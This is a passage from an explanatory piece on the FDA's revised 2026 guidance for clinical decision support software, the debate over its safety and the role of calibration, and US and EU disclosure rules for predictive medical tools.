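Developers had complained that the 2022 guidance made software worse. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) reports the criticism that they had to build artificial choices into tools even where guidelines clearly favoured one treatment. The guidance also discouraged developers from showing probabilities, which was even harder to defend because it was meant to protect clinicians' judgement and probabilities inform that judgement. Clinicians and patients can apply their own threshold to a calibrated probability, but they have to guess how likely the disease is if the software only lists options without numbers.

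Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA had been too cautious about low-risk software, but they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. Risk scores that haven't been properly validated can harm patients. They also find it unusual that the FDA made the changes without asking for public comment. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports that, a day after the first version came out, the agency withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The law firms disagree about the scale of the change. Sheppard Mullin calls it a significant shift, whereas Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), sees no fundamental deregulation because much of the earlier policy remains. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) likewise calls the updates incremental.

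The safety objection is the more serious one, because the FDA's new criteria for review are based on inputs, users and urgency, not performance. Two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk with similar inputs would be regulated the same way, even if one was well calibrated and the other overestimated risk, as the NICE version of the Framingham model did. When such a model is sold without review, the hospital that buys it may be the first to find out whether it is well calibrated.

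The fourth criterion offers some protection. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the intended patients, the required inputs, the data used to develop the model and the results of validation studies. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected inputs for each patient. This would help the surgeon who wants to know what ADNEX has already taken into account. But the recommendations are not binding, and they do not specify a calibration plot, a decision curve or the reasons for a cut-off. Gonzalez and Newberger interpret the 2026 text as recommending less detail than before, partly to avoid overloading clinicians with information.

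### Disclosure rules in the United States and Europe

Separate US rules apply to certified electronic patient record systems, whether or not the FDA regulates the software inside them. A federal rule published in January 2024 required suppliers of these systems, from 2025, to give users a standard set of facts about each predictive tool they supply. Suppliers must state the tool's intended use, how its developers checked it for fairness, and measures of its validity in test data and, where available, in external data. They must also state whether the output is a prediction, a classification, a recommendation or something else. Suppliers can choose the measures of validity, so an AUROC without a calibration result could be enough. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a wider reduction in the certification rules.

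The European Union has no equivalent of the US exemption for probabilities. Its Medical Device Regulation generally places software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in a risk class that requires independent assessment before sale. The instructions for use must state the device's performance characteristics, whether the software calculates a risk or recommends an operation.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems in devices that need such an assessment. The instructions must state each system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and the circumstances that could change it. They must also help users interpret the output and, where appropriate, report performance in specific groups of people. The people who oversee a system must be able to stay aware of automation bias. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November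 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year.

Neither European law prescribes particular performance measures, and "accuracy" can mean a figure at a single cut-off. A hospital that wants a calibration plot, a decision curve or the reasoning behind a threshold should therefore ask for them before signing a contract.
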